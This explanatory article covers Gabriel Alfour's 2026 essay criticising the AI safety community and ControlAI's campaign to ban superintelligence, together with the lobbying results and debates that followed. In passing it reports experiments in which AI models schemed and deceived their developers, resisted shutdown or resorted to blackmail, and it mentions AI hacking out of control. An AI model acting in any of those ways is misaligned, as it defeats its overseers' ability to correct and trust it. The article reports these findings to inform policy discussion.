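# Gabriel Alfour's "The Spectre haunting the 'AI Safety' Community" and the campaign to ban superintelligence

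## Gabriel Alfour, ControlAI and the proposed ban on superintelligence

*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* is an essay by Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture and an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI. He published it on 21 February 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on the dangers of AI discuss research and strategy. He argues that for a decade the AI safety community (the researchers, policy staff and donors who try to make advanced AI less dangerous) has avoided telling politicians and the public plainly that AI could kill everyone and which policies would prevent it. "The Spectre" is his name for the social process that he believes keeps producing respectable alternatives to saying so.

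Alfour published his accusation on LessWrong, where many readers do the kinds of work he criticises, and some of them disputed his evidence in the comments. A podcast of the forum's curated and popular posts carried a narrated version the next day. Alfour could also point to ControlAI's results. The group had spent more than a year briefing British lawmakers about the risk of extinction, and many of them had agreed to back its campaign publicly.

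Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills everyone, usually by escaping human control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. But Alfour reports that policy experts warned ControlAI that extinction and superintelligence were far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

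Much of the field works on something other than a ban. Some researchers run model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and whether it behaves dangerously. Others work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to test the most powerful models and advise ministers.

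### Alfour, Conjecture and ControlAI

Alfour came to the subject from theoretical computer science. According to the notes to *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he developed a programming language and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy soon after university. Using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, made him increasingly concerned about catastrophe. He joined EleutherAI, an online community that built open-source language models, where he met Connor Leahy, one of its founders. Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black, another EleutherAI founder, started Conjecture in March 2022, according to the company's *Our Story*. Conjecture was a venture-backed, for-profit company in London, and its founders aimed to solve what they called the control problem, which is how to build AI systems that people can steer and audit.

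In the interview Alfour said that AI would most likely "ruin everything", though people could do a lot to avoid it. His reasoning starts with technology in general, which he illustrates with a graph of the radius of the biggest bomb that a given sum can buy. At some point the radius covers the whole Earth, and he doubts that present institutions are resilient enough to prevent a detonation. In his view, AI speeds up this process, and AI that carries out AI research could produce a jump too sudden for anyone to manage. He also complained that people sneer at institutions when they could be improving them, which helps explain why the strategy he devised for ControlAI works through parliaments and ministries.

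Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and is its chief executive. It is a nonprofit company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby, in the US. It began with three short campaigns, on the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction risk from superintelligence.

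ControlAI and Conjecture have had people in common and have written together. Alfour co-founded Conjecture and advises ControlAI. Leahy, who was Conjecture's chief executive and also advised ControlAI, announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down and that he was becoming ControlAI's US director. In late 2024, Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Adam Shimi and Chris Scammell wrote *The Compendium*, a long exposition of the extinction argument for lay readers. Scammell was then Conjecture's chief operating officer, as Wood (2024) noted in *The Narrow Path* when introducing a webinar on *The Compendium* and ControlAI's own policy plan. ControlAI's *About Us* lists Shimi as a policy researcher.

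Neither ControlAI's account of itself nor Conjecture's history mentions the other organization, so they don't show whether Conjecture helped to pay for the campaign or lent it staff at the start. ControlAI's Washington office told the lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag, that it was funded mainly by donations between February and December 2025. Alfour designed ControlAI's strategy, so he is judging his own work when he compares its methods with other people's.

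### What ControlAI wants to prohibit

That strategy is the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), which ControlAI launched in March 2025. Campaigners first design policies against the development of superintelligence and against "precursor technologies", the abilities that would lead to it. They then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants, journalists and members of the executive, and try to get each to take a position on those policies. Anyone may carry out the plan in their own country without ControlAI's permission. In the February essay, Alfour reduces political change to four stages: attention, information, persuasion and action. The DIP is his way of working through them.

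ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* defines superintelligence as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". An AI that outperformed every individual expert in every subject might still not meet this definition. A law that prohibited only superintelligence itself would therefore take effect very late, possibly too late for anyone to enforce it, so the ban's effectiveness depends largely on the rules on precursors.

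ControlAI gives automated AI research and hacking as two examples of precursors. Automated research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one, faster than people can follow. An AI skilled at hacking might break out of the computers on which its developer runs it. ControlAI would prohibit such capabilities along with the deliberate development of superintelligence. Before running an AI, a company would have to demonstrate that the system will not use a forbidden capability. ControlAI also proposes a licensing system for advanced AI. The DIP sets no numerical threshold, such as a limit on computing power, and does not explain how a company could prove that a capability will stay unused. ControlAI left the detail to briefs for individual countries and to a longer document.

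That document is *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI's staff published in 2024 with Miotti as lead author. Its premises are that nobody has a method for controlling something more intelligent than humans, and that nobody can tell in advance how intelligent an advanced AI will be. *A Narrow Path* proposes three phases. In the first, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The second, Stability, adds international institutions so that the controls do not collapse over time. In the third, Flourishing, transformative AI is built under human control, using a science that can measure intelligence and engineering methods that make systems safe by design.

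The DIP follows a similar order, in which individual countries act first at home and their example and pressure then build towards a treaty. Miotti (2026) repeated the demand in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments not to wait for another warning shot. By then the idea had reached legislatures, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the US and the UK.

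ControlAI distinguishes this ban from opposition to AI in general. On its page about its American work, it declines to support moratoriums on data centres because they do not address the extinction risk. The statement it asks UK lawmakers to sign praises specialised AI for science and medicine. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is milder than the ban ControlAI proposes. But the ban would affect much more than superintelligence. ControlAI's leaders concede that it would, at a minimum, significantly slow the improvement of general-purpose AI.

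### The case for a prohibition

In the February essay, Alfour argues for candour about extinction and for the DIP, but largely takes for granted that superintelligence must be stopped. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, an April 2026 plan by Miotti, Alfour and their ControlAI colleague Alex Amadori, gives a fuller argument for a ban.

The three authors acknowledge that some experts have ideas for building superintelligence safely, but argue that none of these ideas has broad support among experts. They say nearly everyone can agree, however, that superintelligence will not kill anybody if nobody builds it. This argument is about consensus, and one of the ideas could still work even if few experts support it.

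Amadori makes a stronger argument in comments on LessWrong. He says that a plan for surviving superintelligence without a global ban has to overcome three problems. The first is war, because a country that cannot be sure its rival is not building superintelligence has a reason to attack before the rival gains a decisive advantage. The second is competition, because developers in a race cut corners on safety, and Amadori thinks safety research is far behind schedule even without that pressure. The third is that whoever wins and stays in control would hold unchecked power over everyone else, and he would not trust a company or a group of countries with it. Amadori allows that one developer might get far enough ahead to escape the first two problems, but he considers this extremely unlikely and points out that it would lead to the third. Someone who expects safety research to succeed soon has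 less to fear from the second problem, but that success alone would not prevent war or concentrated power.

Even if a ban is necessary, Miotti and his co-authors expect governments to be under constant pressure to settle for half-measures. A real ban would require countries to forgo economic and military advantages and to bring reluctant states on board with a costly mix of incentives and penalties. They think only an understanding that human survival depends on preventing superintelligence can outweigh that pressure. From this they derive two requirements for any campaign.

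Awareness has to be widespread. A country's executive branch negotiates treaties, and the authors observe that officials seldom adopt a bold position by themselves and pursue it to the end. They respond to colleagues, advisers, family and the news, and more formally to legislatures, polls and elections. If all of these favor a prohibition, it can become a national priority. If only a small faction asks for it, the rest of the system will ignore or even purge that faction.

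The authors argue that awareness also has to be specifically about extinction, because a vague dislike of AI produces weak, unfocused laws that leave the development of superintelligence untouched. They cite the environmental movement, which in their account welcomed anyone with good feelings about the environment, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups, and ended up opposing nuclear power and carbon capture. Many environmentalists would reject this reading, and one example is weak support for a general rule about campaigns. ControlAI still applies the rule strictly, and counts it as a failure if its staff spend time promoting concern about job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons. Its own deepfake campaign would not meet this standard today, although the authors still defend that campaign as sincere.

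Miotti and colleagues are optimistic because almost nobody wants to die. Campaigns over abortion or cannabis set one part of the public against another, and each side has to outspend its opponent. Extinction would kill rich and poor, left and right alike, so they expect far less organised resistance. They argue that states also share an interest in preventing superintelligence, as long as building it carries a significant risk of killing everyone. They plan to concentrate on the G7, the most powerful countries they are confident they can influence by democratic means, which leaves out China. They suggest the ban would hold if the US and China both concluded that it served their national interests, or if the countries behind it were strong enough to deter everyone else.

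The weak point is that a shared danger restrains governments only if they believe in it. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence, or that mainly learns from the warnings that it would be a powerful weapon, has a reason to build it first. LessWrong readers raised this objection to the April plan and pointed to OpenAI, whose founders knew the arguments about extinction and started an AI company anyway. Amadori answered that those founders were entrepreneurs and researchers who carried on with their usual work. Decisions in a democracy involve many more people, he argued, which should favour caution once people understand the risk. He added that the temptation to build superintelligence depends on ignorance, because a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control gives them no power. He gave no example of a government that had learned of the danger and held back. His reply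 is a prediction about how politicians will behave, and the DIP is in effect a test of that prediction.

A reader also asked the authors what would happen if they won. They answered that a ban would permanently need institutions that adapt as technology advances and people who enforce the rules. Powerful AI would still exist and disrupt society. They acknowledged that the coalition behind the ban might become hostile to technology in general, which they called a bad outcome, though better than extinction. ControlAI could close. Amadori has separately written that a prohibition does not solve the problem indefinitely but gives humanity extra decades to work out what to do, which fits the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*. The authors said it was unclear to them whether anyone should build superintelligence at the end of that time, under sound institutions and by a just process. They were sure only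 that any attempt to build it safely would need the ban first.

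## What the essay argues

Alfour argues that few politicians understand the risk of extinction because nobody has told them about it. He writes that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence, the risk that it kills everyone, or what it would take to prevent that. He thinks most AI policy organisations wrongly act as if politicians already knew the arguments and needed careful persuading, so they worry about respectability and the Overton window. Experts who warned ControlAI about the window also thought it could not raise binding regulation with politicians, and some advised it to work on "current issues". ControlAI went ahead anyway. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign statement.

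Reports from the meetings support the diagnosis. García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with the British parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to study AI.

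Similar evidence from Washington predates ControlAI. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Most staffers had no strong opinion and were grateful to meet someone who would explain what a language model was. Orpheus had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction.

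By April 2026 ControlAI had met lawmakers more than 300 times, and Miotti and colleagues restated the diagnosis under the heading "Awareness is the bottleneck". Most of the lawmakers had never had extinction risk explained to them and had not heard of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The April plan blames experts who are worried but seldom say so. Politicians are unimpressed that a chief executive signed one sentence three years ago, because they would expect someone who feared human extinction to keep talking about it. The plan's example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When a US senator asked whether he had meant the effect on jobs, Altman talked about jobs.

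### The Simple Pipeline

Alfour divides political change into four steps, which he calls the Simple Pipeline: attention, information, persuasion and action. To get attention, ControlAI advertises to the public and sends cold emails to politicians. It informs the public through long written explanations such as *The Compendium*, and politicians through in-person briefings. Alfour defines persuasion as getting people to care, and action as getting them to do something. ControlAI had mostly worked on attention and information, and in February he said it was moving on to action. He admits that ControlAI skips persuasion, which he calls "literally the easiest step", because people already care about staying alive.

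The other steps take more work. García Martínez followed up unanswered emails relentlessly, and some recipients thanked her for it. Miotti and colleagues assume that the average member of the public must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. The information step is difficult because little of the available material suits a busy politician. A book takes more of a lawmaker's time than a briefing does. Alfour relies most on the 2023 statement, but he says it is getting old and its signatories have been less explicit since.

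Representatives find it hard to act because each can do very little alone. In García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a parliamentarian interrupts her explanation to ask what one person could do, and objects that someone can go home "very aware" and still have no idea how to act. García Martínez has since suggested specific next steps earlier in the conversation. Alfour likewise says that campaigners have to find a suitable action for each person.

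The claim about persuasion is the least secure part of the pipeline. A LessWrong reader pointed out that persuading people usually means convincing them that something is true, which often takes more than telling them. ControlAI's briefings do a good deal of this convincing. García Martínez shows lawmakers the 2023 statement and lets them read the names. If she opened by asserting that AI could cause extinction, they would ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority. She also has answers for people who think technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment, and for those who think regulation is hopeless because governments cannot even keep videos of suicides off the internet. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones", and a parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any project that was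 too dangerous.

Alfour's claim is plausible on his own definition. Someone who believes that a technology may well kill everyone probably needs no further argument to care. But convincing people of that risk is the difficult part, and Alfour counts it as informing them.

The number of signatures doesn't show how easy lawmakers are to persuade. Some of the 112 supporters signed without a meeting, so dividing 112 by the 150 briefings overstates how often a briefing led to a signature. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, puts the share who signed after a briefing at about 48.5% as of May 2026, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported a year earlier. (lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they used ControlAI's figures.) About half of the lawmakers briefed therefore did not sign. Some may have doubted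 the case, and others may have believed it but not wanted their names on a public list. Alfour would call the first a failure of persuasion and the second a failure of action, but the number of signatures doesn't show how common each was.

Lawmakers can also learn that very powerful AI may be coming and draw the opposite conclusion. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 analysis, used AI models to search and score the public statements of every member of Congress. About 20 members seemed to take seriously the prospect of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, which fits Alfour's diagnosis, although a silent politician may still be well informed. But of the members who seemed to take AGI seriously, seven were mainly or only worried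 about losing a race to China. They may never have heard a proper argument that AI could cause human extinction, but if they have, information alone was not enough to make them cautious.

### The Spectre

Alfour says that when he explains the pipeline to people in AI safety, they usually nod along and then tell him about a project of their own. Often it is technical work, such as evaluations or interpretability, which he thinks does not address the main problem while companies race towards superintelligence. Otherwise it is an AI awareness campaign that leaves out extinction because it is awkward to talk about.

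He then lists respectable ways to work on the problem without having to tell the public or a lawmaker that AI might kill everyone, and sarcastically calls them coincidences. An investor who worries about extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join the safety department of an AI company or, if they dislike that conflict of interest, an independent evaluation organisation or a government institute. A policy specialist can work at one of many think tanks that, according to Alfour, almost never mention extinction plainly to policymakers. A philanthropist can pay for any of this.

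Alfour says the Spectre grew out of many people's fear and unease, a community that rewards plans which are "too-clever-by-half", technological optimists' ambition to build AGI, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies. He calls it an optimisation process, meaning that many people's choices keep selecting for the same result without anyone planning it. Projects that donors and colleagues find less troublesome attract money and recruits. The people involved feel professional and politically sophisticated rather than evasive, and think they have found a clever way round a subject that sounds too extreme.

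He includes ControlAI's own past, saying that its early campaigns were a way to attract funding and mentioned extinction alongside many other subjects. Even after it raised money for a sustained campaign about superintelligence, it first used traditional methods, and its staff could not tell how much they had contributed to events. ControlAI now uses its measure of success to try to stop staff from drifting towards easier subjects. It counts a British lawmaker's speech or article only if the text explicitly mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and only if ControlAI briefed the lawmaker beforehand. This keeps staff on the topic, but it doesn't show whether raising the topic is bringing a ban closer.

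According to Alfour, the harm is that money, talent and attention went elsewhere for a decade. Potential donors repeatedly asked him why they should not fund a less problematic project, and he answered that those projects don't work. Meanwhile, the AI companies got a head start, and politicians and the public are only now hearing about the risk of extinction, with the race already under way. García Martínez cites a May 2025 estimate that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. That fits the complaint about talent, but it doesn't show why people chose research.

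Orpheus's experience in 2023 is better evidence, because it comes from outside ControlAI and concerns motives. The great majority of the AI governance people Orpheus consulted had never spoken to congressional staffers, and one fairly prominent figure told Orpheus not to. Orpheus found that the culture in Washington discouraged people from saying directly what they believed. In the meetings, Orpheus mentioned superintelligence and loss of control only as part of a longer list of dangers, and later regretted not emphasising them more. But Orpheus also thought some of the caution was reasonable, because clumsy newcomers could damage existing efforts and some insiders would lose influence if they were completely direct. Those insiders would have kept quiet even if they had no friends at AI companies and felt no unease about the subject.

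### Alfour's advice to policy organisations

Alfour wants AI policy organisations to concentrate on getting lawmakers' attention and informing them about superintelligence, extinction and the policies that would prevent it. He also wants them to make sure their staff mention extinction when they talk to politicians. Until that work is done, he says, they have no standing to talk about the Overton window. In his view, campaigners may start considering "practical compromises" once they know that all politicians have been informed, for instance because those politicians have publicly supported a campaign. This is a demanding condition, since Britain alone has 650 MPs, plus the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures.

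Alfour gave a second reason in the comments under the essay. He thinks people at a policy organisation who believe in extinction risk are being dishonest if they do not make that abundantly clear, whatever the political results. He says many people shared this intuition, but others frightened them out of acting on it by insisting that honesty was bound to fail. This is the strongest version of his argument, because he only has to show that candour does not ruin a campaign, not that it works better than everything else.

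The signatures show that some politicians will sign a statement that mentions extinction. When ControlAI first tried out its statement, a number of staffers and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a text with the word "extinction" in it, and she admits she sometimes believed them. The statement also mentions superintelligence and binding regulation, so its signatories have contradicted every part of the experts' warning as Alfour reports it. It does not mention a ban, so a signature doesn't show whether a politician would support one.

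Alfour goes further and says that the alternatives "don't work". ControlAI's signatures cannot establish this, because they measure only what ControlAI did. Its briefings also depend on other people's research. García Martínez recommends using experiments by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research to show lawmakers that AI might escape human control. In these experiments, AI models schemed in pursuit of a goal, for instance by deceiving their developers. Alfour lists evaluators among the people the Spectre has diverted, yet Apollo supplied material for his information step.

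The signatures gathered since late 2024 also don't show what politicians would have said in 2016. García Martínez believes outside events have helped her, as sexualised deepfakes made the harms of AI a political issue and its rapid progress became visible in daily life. Orpheus's meetings suggest that candour could have worked by mid-2023, but that is much later than 2016.

It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the Spectre. Alfour grants that every alternative it produces is intellectually defensible, so a good argument for interpretability does not contradict his claim. He anticipates two objections, that his results hold only for the UK and that signing a statement is not regulation. He calls them fair but asks readers why these were their first thoughts, which means that an objection to the Spectre can be treated as evidence of it.

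Some observations could still help test Alfour's account. If an organisation kept quiet about extinction because it expected ridicule, it should start mentioning it once a hundred lawmakers have signed a statement on the subject. If it finds a new reason for silence instead, his account becomes more convincing. If ties to AI companies explain the pattern, people without such ties should be less drawn to technical work. The Spectre does not explain researchers who speak openly about extinction and choose interpretability anyway, since they are not avoiding the subject.

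People can also accept much of the diagnosis but reject the remedy. The discussion of *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that research is not the main obstacle, because companies and governments already have many cheap safety measures that they fail to use. But the measures include evaluations and incident reporting, partly because these would show whether AI development is on a safe course.

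### Signing a statement and passing a law

A LessWrong commenter distinguished fake political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from real ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. The commenter argued that attention and information may be enough to get politicians to take fake actions, but that they have to be persuaded of the underlying worldview before they take real ones. If so, ControlAI has been able to skip persuasion only because it has asked for so little.

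Alfour replied that this was easy to say in hindsight, once the statements existed but the laws did not. He asked for a definition of "real" that meant more than "hard" or "not done yet". He said he was aiming for a sequence of political actions that anyone can verify, each more difficult and important than the last. ControlAI first asked lawmakers for signatures, then began counting public declarations about extinction or superintelligence. By April 2026 it had counted 21 in the UK.

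Research on legislatures gives the commenter some support. In 1974 the political scientist David Mayhew described "position taking". Wikisum's *Mayhew*, a student summary of his book, explains this as using votes and speeches more to stake out a popular position than to change policy. According to Brown School's *Legislative Decision-Making can be Influenced by Testimony*, only 6% of 862 US state legislators surveyed in 2012 said that testimony at hearings changed their vote. Most said it made them more aware of an issue or led them to take some action, such as further research. *Limits of Lobbying* describes two earlier studies, neither of which found that policy expertise alone reliably changes what legislators do. In one, lobbying legislators' staff shifted the legislators' positions only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner. García Martínez has learned something similar, and now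 accepts when an MP offers to queue for coffee.

Other findings support Alfour. LegBranch's *Honest messengers* reports that members of Congress take much the same positions in symbolic votes as in votes that could change policy, though a signature on a campaign statement commits a politician to less than a formal vote does. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* reports that when a legislator joins a new committee in the middle of a term, colleagues who usually sponsor bills with that legislator start to vote with him or her more often on the committee's subjects. Lawmakers seem to follow whichever colleague knows most, so a few well-informed supporters could influence many others. García Martínez says this began to happen in Westminster after the first 40 or 50 signatures, when supporters started introducing her to their colleagues.

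Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, is a useful test case. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. In 2023 he said that advanced AI had "freaked" him out and called for regulation. A year later, in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. "Maybe we should be scared," he said, but he would need to know what harm he was trying to stop before he could legislate. He was asking for more information, as Alfour would expect, but he had already heard the warning, cared about it and signed the statement.

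## Why other safety advocates disagree

Most of the people Alfour criticises agree with him that AI could kill everyone. Some resent the charge that they have been dishonest about that risk. Others think his campaign depends on research he dismisses, that loud warnings can speed up an AI race, or that governments should tighten controls on AI step by step.

### Lying and leaving things out

The quarrel over honesty began more than two years before the Spectre essay. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused many people in AI safety of privately wanting a halt to AGI development while publicly supporting something weaker. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models grow stronger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that promoted these policies, had presented them as a "pragmatic middle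 ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they were repeatedly told they spoke for a minority because supporters of the policies kept quiet about wanting a halt.

In their view, anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the intention. They called this "lying for personal gain" because people who kept quiet gained influence. They named Paul Christiano, who led ARC, and called his silence the loudest.

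Christiano answered in the comments that he had never hidden his views. He had often said that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. Leahy and Alfour could reasonably find his position too cautious, but he had not been silent about the risk.

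Leahy and Alfour put the chance of everyone dying at more than 10% unless AGI progress stopped, and said many in the field privately agreed. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the people they attacked, doubted that they agreed. He said many of them expected other policies to bring the risk below 10%. He thought scaling policies could reduce it to under 5% if a regulator required them and companies carried them out well.

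He also found the idea of a pause too vague to endorse. If companies stopped training larger models while chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might leap ahead once the pause ended. A sufficient pause would be closer to asking the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. He said it was a hard technical problem to work out which kind of pause would be better than well-run scaling policies, and that this was a major reason people didn't simply announce that they wanted one. He agreed, though, that organisations should state their views on the danger clearly. When another commenter, Joe Collman, objected that the phrase "pragmatic middle ground" made a pause sound not even worth arguing about, Greenblatt conceded that ARC should have noted that its conclusion wasn't obvious.

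Eric Neyman, who worked at ARC, objected to the accusation of bad faith. He argued that people cannot reason together once one side treats the other's words as calculated moves, so such an accusation needs very strong evidence, and he found little in the essay. He also asked Leahy and Alfour whether they had any connection with ControlAI, which was then campaigning anonymously against responsible scaling. The group had sent a truck round London's Parliament Square playing a video of Christiano's estimates of the chance of disaster, with a slogan on the back that described responsible scaling as "No checks, No limits, No control". ControlAI then updated its website to name Miotti as its director and disclose Miotti's job at Conjecture. Leahy and Alfour had demanded openness from others but had not mentioned this connection in their essay.

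Other readers thought the two had described something real. Eli Tyre had talked to a number of policy people while evaluating a grant, and thought many in the field said only true things but left out whatever would hurt their credibility. They might warn about AI-designed bioweapons, for example, while worrying more about an AI takeover. Tyre would call this lying only if they also misled someone who asked them directly. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to a hearing where a senator directly asked Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, about the risk from AGI and how soon it might matter. Matheny began his answer with "I don't know" and moved on to regulation. Tyre thought that if Matheny held the views Tyre expected him to hold, the answer was misleading at best. Another reader first thought Matheny had only been expressing uncertainty about timing, but later agreed that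 he had avoided the subject of risk.

Much of the argument was about the word "lying". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared under the names Leahy and Gabe, a reader gave the example of someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That person is dishonest only if they misrepresent their preference for $20. Alfour answered his critics in *On Lies and Liars*, where he defined lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition, people who repeat what their group says can lie by accident, or while being as honest as they can. The definition covers omissions, but it weakens the original charge, because someone who lies by accident is not doing it for personal gain.

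Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said he would press a button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, and he agreed that experts should say plainly that AI could be catastrophic. But he did not want them to call for a generic pause, because he thought it would be bad policy. In his view, climate scientists helped their cause by saying that climate change was a real risk, while pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy did a lot of harm. His distinction between warning of a danger and endorsing a policy also applies to Alfour's 2026 advice to tell politicians about extinction and the policies needed to prevent it, since a policy expert who thinks a ban would fail can honestly warn about extinction but not recommend the ban.

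### The deepfakes campaign

One commenter on the Spectre essay complained that Alfour was treating everyone who chose to work for evaluators, government institutes or more cautious policy groups as "somehow morally corrupt". The commenter said that to justify this, Alfour would need to show that his own methods clearly worked better. Alfour replied that he was writing mainly for people who value honesty for its own sake, and who would find it dishonest to believe in extinction risk and keep quiet about it. He argued that if staff at the UK's AI Security Institute care mainly about extinction, it is bad that the institute's report on AI trends does not mention it.

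Habryka then questioned ControlAI's honesty. He said its earlier campaign against deepfakes had exaggerated the problem, cherry-picked statistics and made almost no arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, mostly to slow AI down. Leaving aside the risk of extinction, he thought that if AI were heavily regulated because of deepfakes, the drawbacks would far outweigh the benefits.

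Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said ControlAI had written the page for the general public and set out its full arguments in a separate report. The page warned that anyone with internet access could make a deepfake from one photo or a ten-second voice recording, and Alfour pointed to scams and nonconsensual pornography. He asked Habryka which passages overstated the danger and invited him to make his case against regulation. He did not say in that exchange how much fear of extinction had motivated the campaign.

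ControlAI's motive for its deepfake campaign matters because of how Alfour defines lying. Deepfakes do hurt people, and ControlAI's leaders maintain that the campaign was sincere. But Alfour has said that ControlAI began with short campaigns to get its funding started. If its leaders wanted rules on deepfakes mainly for a reason other than that harm and did not tell the public, they did what he had condemned in supporters of scaling policies. Habryka offered only a guess about their motives, and Alfour did not settle the question.

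Someone on LessWrong later accused ControlAI's leaders of being "consistently deceptive" about extinction risk. Miotti responded with a list of about a dozen public statements, including Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September 2023. The list is good evidence that they did not hide their beliefs in general, though someone who saw only the deepfakes page would not have learned of them. ControlAI was also careless in quoting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In 2023 its banner on X gave his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction as one in four. He had estimated a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which includes disasters that humanity would survive.

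### Research as evidence for campaigners

One of Alfour's critics looked up what a few of ControlAI's supporters in the House of Commons had said about AI and found a speech by Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, on the dangers of superintelligence. Much of the speech was about Apollo Research's experiments, so the critic concluded that people who test AI models must be of some use even to ControlAI.

Another commenter agreed with Alfour that the straightforward approach worked but thought people should do what they are good at. A physicist should probably study interpretability, an economist should work out what advanced AI would do to the economy, and a good speaker should talk to politicians. The commenter argued that without the research, AI companies could tell lawmakers that nobody had yet tried to make the technology safe. Campaigners can now point to what researchers have tried and how it failed.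 A third reader asked what people should do if they love technical research and would be unhappy lobbying and slightly worse at it than their colleagues.

Alfour gave his fullest answer in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, where he called evaluations harmful and said they should get no further investment. He argued that they make sense only if a law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous systems. He wrote that no such law existed and that, as far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed a model. He also objected that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. He thought companies should have to prove beforehand that their research will not kill everyone.

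His third complaint was that evaluators lack independence. The AI companies decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model and what they may say about it. He quoted the head of METR, another evaluation organisation, who admitted that its early work was not meaningful oversight, because its staff were bound by confidentiality agreements and had no formal authority to raise the alarm. He also listed people who had moved between evaluators and AI companies. Insiders had told him they could not publicly criticise the companies for fear of losing access.

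Alfour admitted that ControlAI had sometimes used evaluators' results, but he considered the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement much more useful. By then, he said, ControlAI tended to cite a report by the research group Palisade on models that resist being shut down, or Anthropic's finding that models may resort to blackmail. Those are also test results, and one comes from a company that ControlAI wants to stop. Campaigners may be able to do without Apollo, but they still need somebody to run experiments.

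Readers disputed Alfour's claim about the law. One commenter, GenericModel, listed the EU's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Texas, and South Korea's framework act, and said evaluators had often helped to get such rules passed. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the EU act requires external evaluations for the most serious risks. GenericModel compared the situation with American drug regulation. In 1962 Congress made manufacturers prove that their drugs were safe and effective, after a disaster had caused public outrage and earlier laws had prepared the way. Others said lawmakers find it easier to require a test that already exists. Alfour's reply to GenericModel discussed only staff moving between organisations and one company he had criticised, and did not address the existing laws. However, none of the laws GenericModel listed bans dangerous capabilities,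 and Alfour had mainly meant a ban of that kind.

### Warnings that encourage a race

Some critics think that warnings about superintelligence have already encouraged a race between companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that "doomer" writing inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI. Leahy and Alfour made a similar connection in 2023, remarking sarcastically that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had ties to the AI safety community. But they blamed people who hid their beliefs to gain influence, rather than the warnings.

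A LessWrong user called 307th told Leahy and Alfour that these companies had made their job much easier. Without them, 307th argued, Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would lead the field, and their executives would dismiss extinction as science fiction. Campaigners would then have no chief executives to quote. This is a serious point, because the evidence ControlAI relies on most is signatures from the heads of AI companies. Another user replied that prominent people took the risk seriously because of what AI could do, and would have reached the same view whoever had built it. There is no way to test which of them is right. Even if 307th is, the companies that gave campaigners well-known executives to quote also added competitors to the AI race.

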